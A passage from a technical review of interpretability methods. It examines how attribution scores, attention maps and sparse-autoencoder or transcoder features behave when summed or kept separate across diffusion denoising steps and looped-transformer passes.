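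The sum of absolute values measures how much a component did in either direction, so it ranks the last component as most active. But it also counts noise as activity. If a component's scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, their absolute values add up to about 4 over 50 steps, while the signed sum is usually within 1 of zero.

The mean gives a typical level per step but ignores order. An experiment in *TSGate* (2026) shows the effects of both. TSGate adds learned biases to the attention layers of an image diffusion model, with different values at each of 50 denoising steps. Setting the biases to zero lowered the model's score on a prompt-following benchmark by 42.8 points. Replacing them with their average over the run changed the score by only 0.9 points, within the margin of error. Reversing their order, which leaves the average unchanged, lowered the score by 2.6 points.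 The average level therefore accounted for most of the benefit, but order also affected the score.

A component's maximum score shows whether it matters strongly at any step, which is useful to know before pruning it. The maximum doesn't measure how long the effect lasts, and when scores are noisy, it tends to rise with the number of steps.

Only the full trajectory distinguishes all four components, but it takes more storage, and a researcher who looks at 50 values instead of one is more likely to find a peak by chance. It also can't restore information that the scores never contained. If single-step ablation gives 0 at every step because the firings are redundant, keeping the zeros separate doesn't help.

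### Splitting influence over passes

Researchers who study *training data attribution* estimate which training examples shaped a model's answer. A common method, TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates how much training on an example $z$ reduced the loss (the error that training minimises) on another example $z'$. Xie, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, set out the derivation. A training update moves the weights from $w_k$ to $w_{k+1}$, and the loss on $z'$ changes by approximately

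$$\ell(w_{k+1}; z') - \ell(w_k; z') \approx \nabla\ell(w_k; z') \cdot (w_{k+1} - w_k)$$

Under plain gradient descent on $z$, the update is $-\eta_k \nabla\ell(w_k; z)$, where $\eta_k$ is the learning rate. Substituting this and adding up the reductions over $K$ saved checkpoints of the model gives

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla\ell(w_k; z) \cdot \nabla\ell(w_k; z')$$

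A positive score means that training on $z$ helped with $z'$.

For a looped transformer, this is one number for all passes. Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers*, split it with a method called *Step-Decomposed Influence*, or SDI. To see how the split works, imagine that each of the $\tau$ passes has its own copy of the weights and that all the copies happen to be equal. By the chain rule, the gradient for the shared weights is the sum of the gradients for the copies:

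$$\frac{d\ell}{dw} = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \phi_t, \qquad \phi_t = \sum_{j} \frac{d\ell}{dh_{t,j}}\, \frac{\partial h_{t,j}}{\partial w}$$

Here $h_{t,j}$ is the hidden vector of token $j$ after pass $t$. The factor $\partial h_{t,j}/\partial w$ is the effect of the weights on the output of that pass for a fixed input. The factor $d\ell/dh_{t,j}$ is the effect of that output on the loss through all later passes.

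The same weight can contribute a different amount to the gradient on each pass. For example, let $h_t = w h_{t-1} + 1$, with $h_0 = 0$, $w = 0.5$ and three passes, and let the loss be $h_3$. The states that enter the passes are 0, 1 and 1.5. Each later pass halves any change, so the passes contribute $0 \times 0.25 = 0$, $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ and $1.5 \times 1 = 1.5$ to the gradient with respect to $w$. These add up to 2, which matches the derivative of $h_3 = w^2 + w + 1$ at $w = 0.5$.

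SDI puts these parts into the formula for TracIn:

$$\mathcal{I}_t(z, z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \nabla\ell(w_k; z) \cdot \phi_t(w_k; z'), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathcal{I}_t(z, z') = \mathrm{TracIn}(z, z')$$

The second equation is the *conservation identity*. It uses only the gradients for the loop's own weights, so it excludes influence through the layers before and after the loop. The identity guarantees only that the parts add up to TracIn, so if TracIn is wrong about an example, at least one of the parts is wrong too.

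The scores $\mathcal{I}_t$ describe the passes that process the test example $z'$. But the training example went through passes of its own, and Kaissis and colleagues also define a matrix that keeps both:

$$\mathcal{I}_{s,t}(z, z') = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \eta_k\, \phi_s(w_k; z) \cdot \phi_t(w_k; z')$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how much the learning signal from pass $s$ on the training example influenced pass $t$ on the test example. Column $t$ sums to $\mathcal{I}_t$, and the whole matrix sums to TracIn. A step-resolved score such as $\mathcal{I}_t$ can still hide cancellation between training passes. Suppose a model makes two passes and the rows of the matrix are $(4, -1)$ and $(-3, 2)$. Both columns sum to 1, which suggests a small, steady benefit, but the first training pass helped the first test pass by 4 and the second harmed it by 3.

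TracIn also sums over checkpoints. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026) predicted that the influence of one example on another can change sign during training and peak sharply when the model enters a new stage of learning. They confirmed this in a toy model. Effects from different periods of training can therefore cancel in TracIn too.

Kaissis and colleagues chose TracIn partly because its inner products are easy to split by pass. The main alternative, influence functions, multiplies the gradients by the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives, and they saw no clear way to split this calculation by pass. Storing a full gradient for every pass and example would take too much memory, so they compressed the gradients by random projection during backpropagation. In a 135-million-parameter model with 32 passes, compression introduced a relative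 error of about 3.9% in the SDI scores.

### Parity, Sudoku and a chat model

In the parity task, a model determines whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Kaissis and colleagues trained a looped transformer on strings of up to 21 bits, with one pass for each bit before the readout. It solved every 40-bit test string. On the alternating string 0101..., the SDI scores rose and fell with a period of four passes. They dropped to zero after the readout because later passes can't affect the answer.

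Kaissis and colleagues then looked for a matching cycle in the hidden state at the answer position. The state nearly returned to its earlier value every four passes (average cosine similarity about 0.95). A clustering algorithm sorted the states into four groups, which the model visited in an almost fixed order. To test whether these groups were enough to explain the answers, the researchers replaced the model's readout with a lookup table that finds the nearest group and returns that group's parity. The table, built from alternating strings, was right on all held-out alternating strings and about 93% accurate on the 40-bit test set.

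The test-set figure is the strongest evidence, because the alternating string would produce a four-pass cycle whatever the model's mechanism. The string's running parity repeats 0, 1, 1, 0, so any model that takes in one bit per pass should show this cycle. The model's confidence in its answer also rose and fell every four passes, which researchers can measure without gradients or training data. SDI helped researchers decide where to look, but the evidence for a four-state mechanism came from the hidden states and the lookup table.

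For Sudoku, the number of passes in training was random, with an average of 32. Kaissis and colleagues summarised each pass by its *SDI energy*, the sum of absolute scores over all training puzzles. Puzzles with more blanks benefited more from additional passes, and their energy decayed more slowly over the run. Kaissis and colleagues also conclude that hard training puzzles exert their influence for longer than easy ones. Their figures support a difference in the amount of influence much better than a difference in its timing:

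| | Easy training puzzles | Hard training puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all influence on easy test puzzles | 28.9% | 37.7% |
| Part of their energy in passes 17–32, easy test puzzles | 24.0% | 24.9% |
| Share of all influence on hard test puzzles | 27.9% | 38.9% |
| Part of their energy in passes 17–32, hard test puzzles | 24.3% | 25.3% |

The late shares differ by only about one percentage point, although both differences are statistically significant. For both groups of training puzzles, about three quarters of the energy falls in the first half of the run. The difficulty of the test puzzle shifts the late share even less, by 0.3 to 0.4 points, perhaps because the two test groups differ by only about three blanks. Because energy is a sum of absolute values, it can't show whether late influence improves or worsens the answers.

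The third model was a chat model with 328 million parameters, trained with four passes on average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, influence grew almost geometrically from one pass to the next, and the last pass usually accounted for at least half of the total. In tests with 2 to 16 passes, influence was concentrated in the last few passes regardless of how many the model made. Kaissis and colleagues hypothesise that the model keeps an implicit count of its passes.

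A simpler explanation may be enough. The term $\phi_t$ includes a pass's effect on the loss through all later passes. In the fading carry-over model, each step halves what it receives, so the last pass gets 53% of the credit in a run of four passes and 50% in a run of sixteen. Influence is concentrated at the end of every run even though this loop has no counter. Measuring how quickly the trained loop shrinks small disturbances would help decide between the two explanations.

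The training procedure may also have contributed. To save memory, Kaissis and colleagues trained this model with truncated backpropagation, which sends the learning signal back through only the last four passes. SDI scores computed from these truncated gradients are always zero for earlier passes, so the researchers recomputed the scores through every pass. This corrects the measurement, but the model still learned without any signal from passes before the last four.

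The ICML 2026 summary of *Step-Resolved Data Attribution for Looped Transformers* lists detecting cancellation among the method's uses. The Sudoku and chat-model results don't test this well, because the Sudoku energies discard the signs and the chat-model results are shares of a signed total, which are hard to interpret if some parts are negative. None of the three experiments involved removing training examples and retraining. Kaissis and colleagues acknowledge that SDI measures how well gradients align and doesn't establish what removing an example would do. TracIn's derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but many current optimisers rescale each update.

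### When some steps have larger gradients

Another Sudoku result points to a general problem with such sums. Puzzles with more influence on themselves also tended to have more influence on test puzzles (rank correlation 0.919). Kaissis and colleagues treat self-influence as a sign of memorisation. But in TracIn, a puzzle's self-influence is the squared length of its gradient, and its influence on other puzzles is proportional to the gradient's length. A puzzle with a large gradient will therefore tend to score high on both, whatever it has in common with the others.

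In diffusion models, the length of the gradient also depends on the noise level. Training shows the model each image at randomly chosen levels, or timesteps, and there is a separate denoising loss $L_t$ for each. In 2024, Xie and colleagues adapted TracIn to this setting by averaging over the timesteps of the test image:

$$\text{Diffusion-TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{k} \eta_k \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla L_t(w_k; z')\right) \cdot \nabla L_{t_{\text{train}}}(w_k; z)$$

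where $t_{\text{train}}$ is the timestep at which the model saw the training image. They also average over several draws of noise. The timesteps here are noise levels that a researcher applies to the finished test image, and not the steps of the run that produced it.

Suppose that the gradient of a test image has length 10 at a noisy timestep and length 1 at a cleaner one. Training images A and B both have gradients of length 1 at each timestep. A's gradient has a cosine of 0.2 with the test gradient at the noisy timestep and 0 at the cleaner one, while B's has a cosine of 0 at the noisy timestep and 0.9 at the cleaner one. Averaging the inner products over the two timesteps gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0.45. Rescaling all the gradients to length 1 first lowers A's score to 0.1 and leaves B's at 0.45, so B now ranks above A.

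Xie and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in a model trained on 10,000 artworks, where gradients were largest towards the noisy end. A training image's score depended partly on chance, because an image that happened to come up at a timestep with large gradients could seem influential for almost any picture. They recalculated the influence of 500 training images with scores near zero, as if the model had seen each at the timestep where its gradient was largest. The images rose by an average of 4,287 places out of 10,000 in the ranking by size of influence.

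Their correction, Diffusion-ReTrac, divides each gradient in the product by its length. In one test, they trained a model on 5,000 photographs of aeroplanes and 200 handwritten zeros. The uncorrected method often listed zeros among the strongest influences on aeroplane pictures, while the corrected one traced both kinds of image to the right source. They also counted how many distinct training images appeared among the ten strongest influences on each of 16 test images. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, the share of distinct images rose from 31% to 96%. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, because a method that picked training images at random would score close to 100%.

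The bias can be easy to miss. When Xie and colleagues used self-influence to find the zeros as outliers, both methods did about equally well, with zeros making up 88% and 86% of the top 100 images. Outliers have large gradients anyway, so a bias towards large gradients does little harm in that test.

Rescaling also changes the meaning of the score. The original inner products estimate a reduction in loss, and the steps with the largest gradients dominate because they contribute most to that estimate. The rescaled score measures how well gradient directions agree, with equal weight for each timestep, so it no longer adds up to an estimated change in loss. It works for finding training images that resemble a particular output, but it isn't a fair way to divide up a total effect.

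Later methods adopted the correction and made further changes. *Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the training images behind a particular concept in a picture, such as a character in a pencil drawing. It scales the gradient at each timestep to the same length and replaces random noising with a deterministic procedure to make the estimates more stable. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) notes that methods that pool scores rely on averages over sampled timesteps and noise, so reducing the sampling variance gives more stable rankings.

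Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, tested such choices by retraining. They removed the training images that a method ranked highest, trained a new model from scratch and regenerated the pictures from the same starting noise. They then measured how reliably this changed the pictures more than removing the same number of random images did, on a scale where 0.5 means no better than random and 1 means perfect separation. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, their method scored 0.835. Putting the gradient lengths back reduced this to 0.783. Using different noise levels and noise draws for the test and training images reduced it to 0.758.

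In this experiment, comparing images at matching noise levels mattered even more than rescaling. The 6.2% drop doesn't measure timestep bias alone, because the normalisation works separately for each image and layer and also removes differences between images at the same noise level. The score averages squared similarities, so it has no sign. It can find images that matter to a picture, but it can't distinguish helpful from harmful influence.

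The steps with the largest gradients may not be the most informative. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), which compares image patches without using gradients, found a stronger attribution signal at low noise levels, while Xie and colleagues found the largest gradients near the high-noise end. The methods and datasets differ, but the contrast suggests that a raw sum can give the most weight to relatively uninformative steps.

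Methods that attribute a model's decisions to its inputs face the same problem. *GRAF-VLA* (2026) explains the actions of robot-control models that produce movements by iterative denoising. It defines its target as the sum of the squared outputs over all $T$ steps,

$$\phi = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \left\| f_\theta(Z_t, C, t) \right\|^2$$

where $Z_t$ is the carried state and $C$ is the information that every step receives from outside the loop. One backward pass on $\phi$ gives the same result as $T$ separate passes added together. This saves computation, but steps with large outputs get more weight, and nobody can recover the individual steps from the total. The method also cuts the gradient between one carried state and the next. Its sum therefore covers the influence of $C$ on each step directly, and leaves out any influence that reaches a later step through an earlier one.

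### Attributing separate points of a run

An earlier paper, *The Journey, Not the Destination* (Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), attributed individual points along a diffusion run to the training data instead of pooling across steps. At each step $t$, it considered the distribution of pictures the model could still produce from the current noisy image $x_t$. The score for that step estimated how each training image affected the model's likelihood of producing such pictures. To reduce computation, the method approximated this distribution with the network's current estimate of the finished picture.

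One of their examples was a picture of a horse from a run that goes from $t=1000$ down to $t=0$. The share of possible outcomes that a classifier labelled as a horse rose steeply between about $t=650$ and $t=500$. Once this rise began, the training images with the most positive influence started to show horses. After $t=500$, when a horse was almost certain, the images with the most negative influence did too. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the negative images could no longer prevent a horse, but could still push the picture towards a different horse, for example one of another colour. They also report that the same training image can have a positive influence early in a run and a negative influence later, which would partly cancel in a signed sum.

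To check the scores by retraining, they removed the top-ranked images for $t=400$ and trained a new model. They used it only between $t=400$ and $t=300$, and the original model completed the run. This changed the distribution of generated pictures more than removing the images that looked most similar to the output. The experiment tests a claim about one part of the run, which none of the SDI experiments did.

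However, adding Georgiev and colleagues' scores over steps gives a number with no clear meaning. The scores at each step measure a different quantity, because the set of possible images shrinks as the run proceeds. SDI, by contrast, divides one quantity, the loss on a test example, among the passes. Georgiev and colleagues left attribution of the full process to future work. Xie and colleagues objected that a separate set of scores for each step is unwieldy when people want one overall attribution, which was part of their reason for averaging.

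### Heat maps summed over denoising

Sums over steps are also common in pictures of what a model attends to. In 2022, Tang, Pandey and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, introduced a method for showing which parts of a generated image each word of the prompt influences. Cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion relate every image patch to every word. DAAM enlarges the attention scores to the size of the image and adds them up. In compact form, with $A^{(i)}_{k,t}$ for the enlarged map of word $k$ from attention layer $i$ at step $t$, the heat map is

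$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i} A^{(i)}_{k,t}[x,y]$$

Tang and colleagues used 50 steps and turned the heat map into an outline by keeping every pixel whose value was at least 40% of the map's maximum. They compared these outlines with hand-drawn ones on two sets of 150 generated images. DAAM reached an average precision of up to 61.0 on common object classes, compared with 18.3 for random outlines.

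This shows that the summed map locates objects in the finished picture well, but not when attention settled on an object's location or whether attention to the word caused the object to appear. If attention to "dog" lay on the left for the first half of a run and on the right for the second, the sum would show two equally strong patches, as it would if the model had attended to both places throughout.

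Xiao and Legrady (2026), in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, keep a DAAM map for every step. They recorded 60 prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 30 steps and the same 16 starting seeds for each prompt. For every word and step, they rescale the map $A$ so that its values add up to 1 and compute its entropy:

$$p(i) = \frac{A(i)}{\sum_j A(j)}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p(i)\log p(i)$$

High entropy means attention is spread over many positions. A second measure compares each map with the next, because attention can move without becoming more concentrated. For a prompt about a bird on a branch, the maps changed most in the early steps and little towards the end. For pairs of words, the display also shows where both maps are high and where one exceeds the other.

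Rescaling also discards information here. Two maps of the same shape have the same entropy even if one contains ten times as much attention, so the entropy curve doesn't show how much attention a word gets. Xiao and Legrady divide every run into four phases for readability but warn against treating these as natural stages. They also caution that attention is not a complete account of the mechanism, and that readers may mistake the maps for proof of causation. Keeping the steps separate shows when attention changed, but testing whether that change affected the output still requires an intervention.

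A compromise is to add up scores over only part of the run. *I2AM* (Park and Jang, 2025) studies models that generate one image from another, for instance by dressing a person in a garment from a photograph. Its method can sum attention over any combination of steps, heads and layers, and one version produces a map for each window of consecutive steps. Before display, the method rescales each map to the range from 0 to 1 and removes low values. The maps can show where attention was at different times, but because each is rescaled separately, equal brightness in two maps doesn't mean equal attention.

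Timing also matters in newer architectures. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied positions that attract an unusually large share of attention. By one measure, this concentration peaked early in the run and then weakened, and the positions receiving the most attention also changed. By another measure, the combined share of the top five positions, it rose over time. So the apparent timing can depend on the measure even when every step is kept separate.

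### Runs of different length

Sums also depend on how many steps a run has. A component that scores 0.2 at every step totals 2 over 10 steps and 10 over 50, although it behaves identically in both runs. The same attention at each step would give a larger raw total over DAAM's 50 steps than over Xiao and Legrady's 30. The 40% threshold hides this difference because it is relative to the highest value in the map.

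If the steps divide up a fixed interval, as in diffusion, researchers can weight each score by the length of its step:

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} s_t\,\Delta_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t = 1$$

With equal steps, $\Delta_t$ is 0.1 in the short run and 0.02 in the long one, and $S$ is 0.2 in both. With unequal steps, $S$ differs from the simple mean because the mean gives too much weight to regions where the sampler takes many small steps.

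This correction is only right for scores that don't already include the step size. In rectified flow, each step changes the image by the estimated velocity times $dt$, so a score for that change already shrinks as the steps get shorter. In the example, it would be 0.02 at each of 10 steps or 0.004 at each of 50, and the plain sum would correctly give 0.2 in both cases. Multiplying by the step size again would give totals of 0.02 for the 10-step run and 0.004 for the 50-step run, even though the two components are identical.

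Looped transformers have no comparable interval. A model that makes 16 passes instead of 4 may do more computation, in which case a larger total attribution score can reflect a real difference. Researchers should then report the total with the number of passes.

Even in diffusion, weighting can't make two runs equivalent, because the number of steps can change the output. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) varied the number of sampling steps in models trained on biased data. The generated images were less biased than the training data with few steps and more biased with many. Attribution scores from a 10-step and a 50-step run may therefore differ because the images differ, as well as because the scores are added over different numbers of steps.

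Researchers also have to decide which steps correspond when they compare or average whole trajectories. The simplest way to do this is to match by step number, but step 5 is halfway through a run of 10 steps and only a tenth of the way through a run of 50. Matching by step number therefore mainly suits runs of equal length, or questions about the first few steps.

Matching by the fraction completed puts all runs on a scale from 0 to 1. *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) similarly divides the timestep by 1,000 for three versions of Stable Diffusion with different step counts. But the same timestep can correspond to different amounts of noise in different models. In rectified flow, the halfway point is an equal mixture of noise and data, while in older diffusion models the mixture depends on the noise schedule $\bar\alpha_t$. Matching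 by the signal-to-noise ratio is more accurate for studying what the network does with an image of a given quality.

Looped models have no noise level to match steps by, and it may be best to count their passes backwards from the end. In the chat model that Kaissis and colleagues studied, the peak was always at the last pass. Averaging runs of 4 and 16 passes by pass number would produce two peaks that look like two stages of computation. Counting backwards would put the peaks in the same place. Matching by fraction completed would also align the ends, but the last pass would fill a quarter of the short run and only a sixteenth of the long one. Kaissis and colleagues note that pass numbers aren't always comparable across examples if the model trains with random numbers of passes or controls when it stops.

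Researchers can also align runs by an event, such as the first pass with a correct Sudoku board or the step at which most possible outcomes contain a horse. This suits questions about what happens just before or after a decision, which may come at different times in different runs. It excludes runs in which the event never occurs, so the average may not represent those runs. The event should be defined by a different measurement than the scores, because aligning runs by their highest score creates a peak in the average even if the scores are pure noise.

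## Image diffusion: from the prompt to the picture

*eDiff-I* (2022) found that the prompt matters mainly early in a run. In 2024, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested *limited-interval guidance*, which applies classifier-free guidance during only part of the run, and found that guidance helps only at intermediate noise levels. In *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process* (2024), Park, Ju and Lee masked parts of the noisy image at each step and compared the network's outputs. The network recovered regions with recognisable content first and fine detail later.

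None of these results identifies the internal features through which the prompt affects the picture. To find them, researchers need a dictionary of features that works at more than one noise level.

### Dictionaries for changing activations

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from activation statistics, which change with the noise level in a diffusion model. Tinaz and colleagues therefore trained separate autoencoders for different steps. In *One-Step is Enough* (2024), Surkov, Wendler and colleagues worked with SDXL Turbo, which needs only a few steps. Switching on individual features changed the pictures in interpretable ways, both in SDXL Turbo and in the larger families SDXL and FLUX.

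Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, used one autoencoder for all steps but gave it the timestep. Before encoding an activation $x$, their method rescales and shifts it by amounts that depend on $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot \big(1 + \text{scale}(t)\big) + \text{shift}(t)$$

The dictionary stays the same across steps, so a feature can keep its identity. Accuracy improved slightly: averaged over the 28 layers of the image model PixArt, the squared error on validation data fell from 0.0123 to 0.0102, and the cosine similarity between original and reconstruction rose from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the positions in each image raised the similarity more, to 0.962, even without the timestep.

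Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, trained one dictionary on whole runs. They recorded activations at six points in a 50-step run of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and joined the six activations at each image position into one long vector. Each feature then has its own course over time. But neighbouring activations are so similar that a linear prediction from the previous point explains about two thirds of the variance. A dictionary trained on the raw vectors would mostly describe what stays the same. Their method, ReSAE, therefore keeps the first activation $a_0$ and replaces each later one with the part that the prediction misses:

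$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Suppose grass enters the picture between the second and third recorded points and stays there. The raw activations show grass at every point from the third onwards, while the residuals show it only once, where it entered. The layer computes a similar activation again at each step rather than passing the previous one on, and the linear prediction captures that regularity.

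Yeung and colleagues tested whether the features reveal when a change occurred by switching the prompt during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They did this for 290 pairs of prompts at four known points. They then used a linear classifier to identify the switch point from the change in the features, a task where random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Dictionary | Does a feature span all steps? | Correct with all features | Correct with five features |
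|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each step, on residuals | No | 63% | 42% |
| Shared by all steps | Yes | 35% | 32% |
| Whole runs, raw activations | Yes | 31% | 33% |
| Whole runs, residuals (ReSAE) | Yes | 45% | 40% |

Separate dictionaries do best when the classifier sees all features, because each feature belongs to one step and so the active features alone show the time step. ReSAE does about as well when the classifier sees only five features, and its features don't need to be matched across steps. But it reconstructs the activations less accurately than the dictionary trained on raw runs, explaining 47% of their variance instead of 58%. Reconstruction error alone therefore doesn't show which dictionary is better for studying a process.

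In a diffusion transformer, Yeung and colleagues switched the image class instead of the prompt and compared ReSAE with a dictionary modelled on TIDE. With five features, ReSAE located the switch in 62% of cases and the TIDE-style dictionary in 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. The two performed equally well once the researchers removed the overall size of the change, which carries much of the timing information in this task. The researchers studied only one layer in each model, and they measured when features change but did not establish what those features cause.

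### Tracing one feature at one step

A *transcoder* predicts a feed-forward block's output from its input, so it can show how features before the block produce the features after it. A sparse autoencoder can't show this because it describes activations at a single point in the network. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied transcoders to FLUX.1 schnell, an image model that needs four denoising steps.

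FLUX keeps two streams of vectors, one for 1,024 image patches and one for 512 text positions. In its first 19 blocks, each stream has its own weights, and the streams exchange information only through a joint attention layer. Another 38 blocks then process both streams together. Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for each stream in the first 16 blocks, 32 in all, with 49,152 features each:

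$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x_{\text{mod}} + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat y = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Here $x_{\text{mod}}$ is the feed-forward block's input after a timestep-dependent scale and shift, as in TIDE, and $\hat y$ is the predicted output.

The researchers retrained the transcoders of two blocks without the timestep to test whether they need it. This made almost no difference in the image stream. In the text stream, the layer 6 transcoder had about twice the error (0.0174 instead of 0.0088), and the layer 12 transcoder needed 109 active features instead of 23 to reach the same error. This may be because the noise level can be inferred from a noisy image patch but not from the vector for a word. That would also fit TIDE's small gain, since PixArt's main layers process image patches.

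With the transcoders in place, Mazur and colleagues explain one feature, at one position and one denoising step, in four stages:

1. They run the original model on a prompt and record its activations at the chosen denoising step.
2. They build a frozen copy of the analysed blocks. Attention keeps the pattern it had on this input, normalisation keeps its scaling factors, and each feed-forward block becomes its transcoder plus the *recorded error*, the part of the output that the transcoder missed. On this input, the copy gives the same output as the original, apart from rounding.
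3. They send a gradient back from the target feature and calculate how much each earlier feature contributed to it.
4. They repeat this for the most influential contributors, using up to 1,000 backward passes, and then remove the weakest nodes and links.

The third stage works because the frozen copy is linear as long as the same features stay active. Let $h^*$ be the target's value before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. It splits exactly into a constant $b^*$ and a sum of contributions:

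$$h^* - b^* = \sum_j A_j, \qquad A_j = z_j\,(g_j \odot m_j)\cdot d_j \ \text{ for a feature } j$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's activation and $d_j$ is the direction it writes. The fixed factors $m_j$ scale the block's output, and the gradient $g_j$ measures how strongly $h^*$ responds to a change in the residual stream after that block. The sum also includes terms for the recorded errors and for the inputs to the first block, which are the noisy image and the encoded prompt.

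Computing one graph takes about 40 minutes on an H100 processor. A graph for a feature in the image stream starts with about 10,000 nodes and ends with about 300. Most of the reduction comes from summing contributions over positions, which can hide cancellation just as summing over steps can.

The decomposition is exact only for the frozen copy, so Mazur and colleagues also tested the graphs on the original model. They ablated single features and compared the resulting changes in other features with the influence the graph predicted. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. The graphs are a useful guide to which connections matter, but they are much less reliable for the original model than for the frozen copy.

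### From text to image

To see how the graphs change during a run, the researchers chose 20 pairs of a prompt and an image-stream feature and traced each at all four steps. On average, sources in the text stream accounted for 89.9% of the total absolute attribution in a graph at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Links between the two streams fell from 14.9% to 2.0% of all links.

They repeated the analysis on FLUX.1 dev, which takes 50 steps, and SD3.5-medium, which takes 40. They matched steps by noise level, where 1 is pure noise, and selected the features again for each model. The table gives the share from the image stream.

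| Noise level | FLUX.1 schnell | FLUX.1 dev | SD3.5-medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1% | 22.1% | 8.5% |
| about 0.75 | 71.4% | 80.4% | 31.0% |
| about 0.5 | 88.9% | 89.2% | 43.8% |
| about 0.25 | 94.6% | 93.9% | 63.9% |

The two FLUX models end up almost identical, while SD3.5-medium makes only part of the same shift. At the lowest noise level in the table, 17.2% of its attribution still comes directly from the encoded prompt, compared with about 1% in the FLUX models.

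These averages describe individual features poorly. In SD3.5-medium, the standard deviation at the lowest noise level is 33 percentage points, and 6 of the 20 features have an image share above 90%. In both FLUX models, the average image share rises at every step, but only 13 of the 20 features have a share that does. The four graphs for a feature may also show different parts of the picture, because the researchers traced the feature in each graph at the position where its value was highest.

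### What the falling text share measures

Each graph covers only one step and takes the noisy image as a given input, so the 5% attributed to the prompt at the last step leaves out any influence the prompt had through earlier steps. If the prompt put a cat into the image at an earlier step, the cat counts as image influence.

A two-step model shows how large this effect can be. At the first step, the network adds $2c$ to an empty image, where $c = 1$ is the strength of the prompt. At the second step, a feature sums the image and a small further contribution from the prompt, so its value is $2c + 0.1c = 2.1$. A graph of the second step assigns 95% of this value to the image and 5% to the text. Removing the prompt at the second step lowers the value by only 0.1, but removing it at both steps lowers it to zero.

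The falling text share therefore concerns the text's direct effect within a step. To measure the text's total effect on the picture, researchers have to intervene and let the run finish. Mazur and colleagues did this with a group of text-stream features for "cat", using 12 prompts with 3 seeds each. They multiplied the features' activations by −30, either at steps 0 and 1 or at steps 2 and 3. Annotators who didn't know which treatment each image had received found that the early intervention removed the cat in 26 of 36 images (72.2%) and the late one in none.

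The late result is convincing because even such an extreme change had no effect on whether a cat appeared, and it agrees with the small text share at late steps. The early result is less specific because the researchers changed steps 0 and 1 together. The average image share was already 71.4% at step 1, so an intervention at that step alone would show whether the text can still determine the subject once the image dominates the graph.

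The graphs also leave out some of the prompt's influence within a step. The method holds the attention pattern fixed, so the graphs miss any effect of the text on where image patches attend. FLUX also feeds a summary of the whole prompt into the scaling factors of every block, and the method holds these factors fixed too. The graphs don't cover the last three two-stream blocks or the 38 blocks that process image and text together. The 5.4% share could therefore understate even the direct effect.

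A substantial part of the attribution has no interpretable source. Mazur and colleagues examined 86 graphs from their case studies and divided $h^* - b^*$ among its sources:

| | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 46.1% | 84.1% |
| Error terms | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Inputs to the first block | 11.9% | 5.9% |
| Removed or below the threshold | 11.9% | 6.5% |

Error terms include what the transcoders missed and contributions from features left untraced when the search reached its limit. For image features, they make up almost a third of the total. The image and text shares also include error terms, so a growing image share doesn't mean that researchers can interpret more of the computation.

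### Changing several features together

A graph can still help researchers choose which features to change. In prompts about dogs, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature with negative links to cat features. Inverting that feature produced no cats in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features produced one. Doing both turned the dog into a cat in 13 of 36. Testing features one at a time would have missed this combination. But the joint test used different strengths from the separate tests, so it doesn't measure the interaction precisely.

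They also studied prompts such as "a white stop sign", for which FLUX often makes the sign red. Suppressing the image feature for red gave the requested colour in 56.2% of 240 images, compared with 36.2% without an intervention. Adding three text features from the graph to the intervention raised this to 82.1%. Using three features that often fire together with the red one instead gave 76.7%, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. The object was unrecognisable in 13.8% of images with the graph's features and 21.7% with the alternatives, but this gap was smaller and not statistically significant when a vision-language model relabelled the images.

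The features from the graph had a clearer advantage on FLUX.1 dev, as measured with the same vision-language model. Among images that were red without intervention, intervening on these features corrected 81.9%, compared with 62.7% for features that fire together. All of these interventions ran at every step, so they show which features matter but not when they matter.

### When layout and style can still change

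Tinaz and colleagues studied timing in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They split the run into an early window (the first 40% of the steps), a middle window (the next 40%) and a final window (the last 20%). To test control over layout, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and reducing them elsewhere. To test control over style, they added one feature, such as a cartoon look, at every position.

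| Window | Object in the intended quarter | Closer to the target style | Average gain in style similarity | Change in the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
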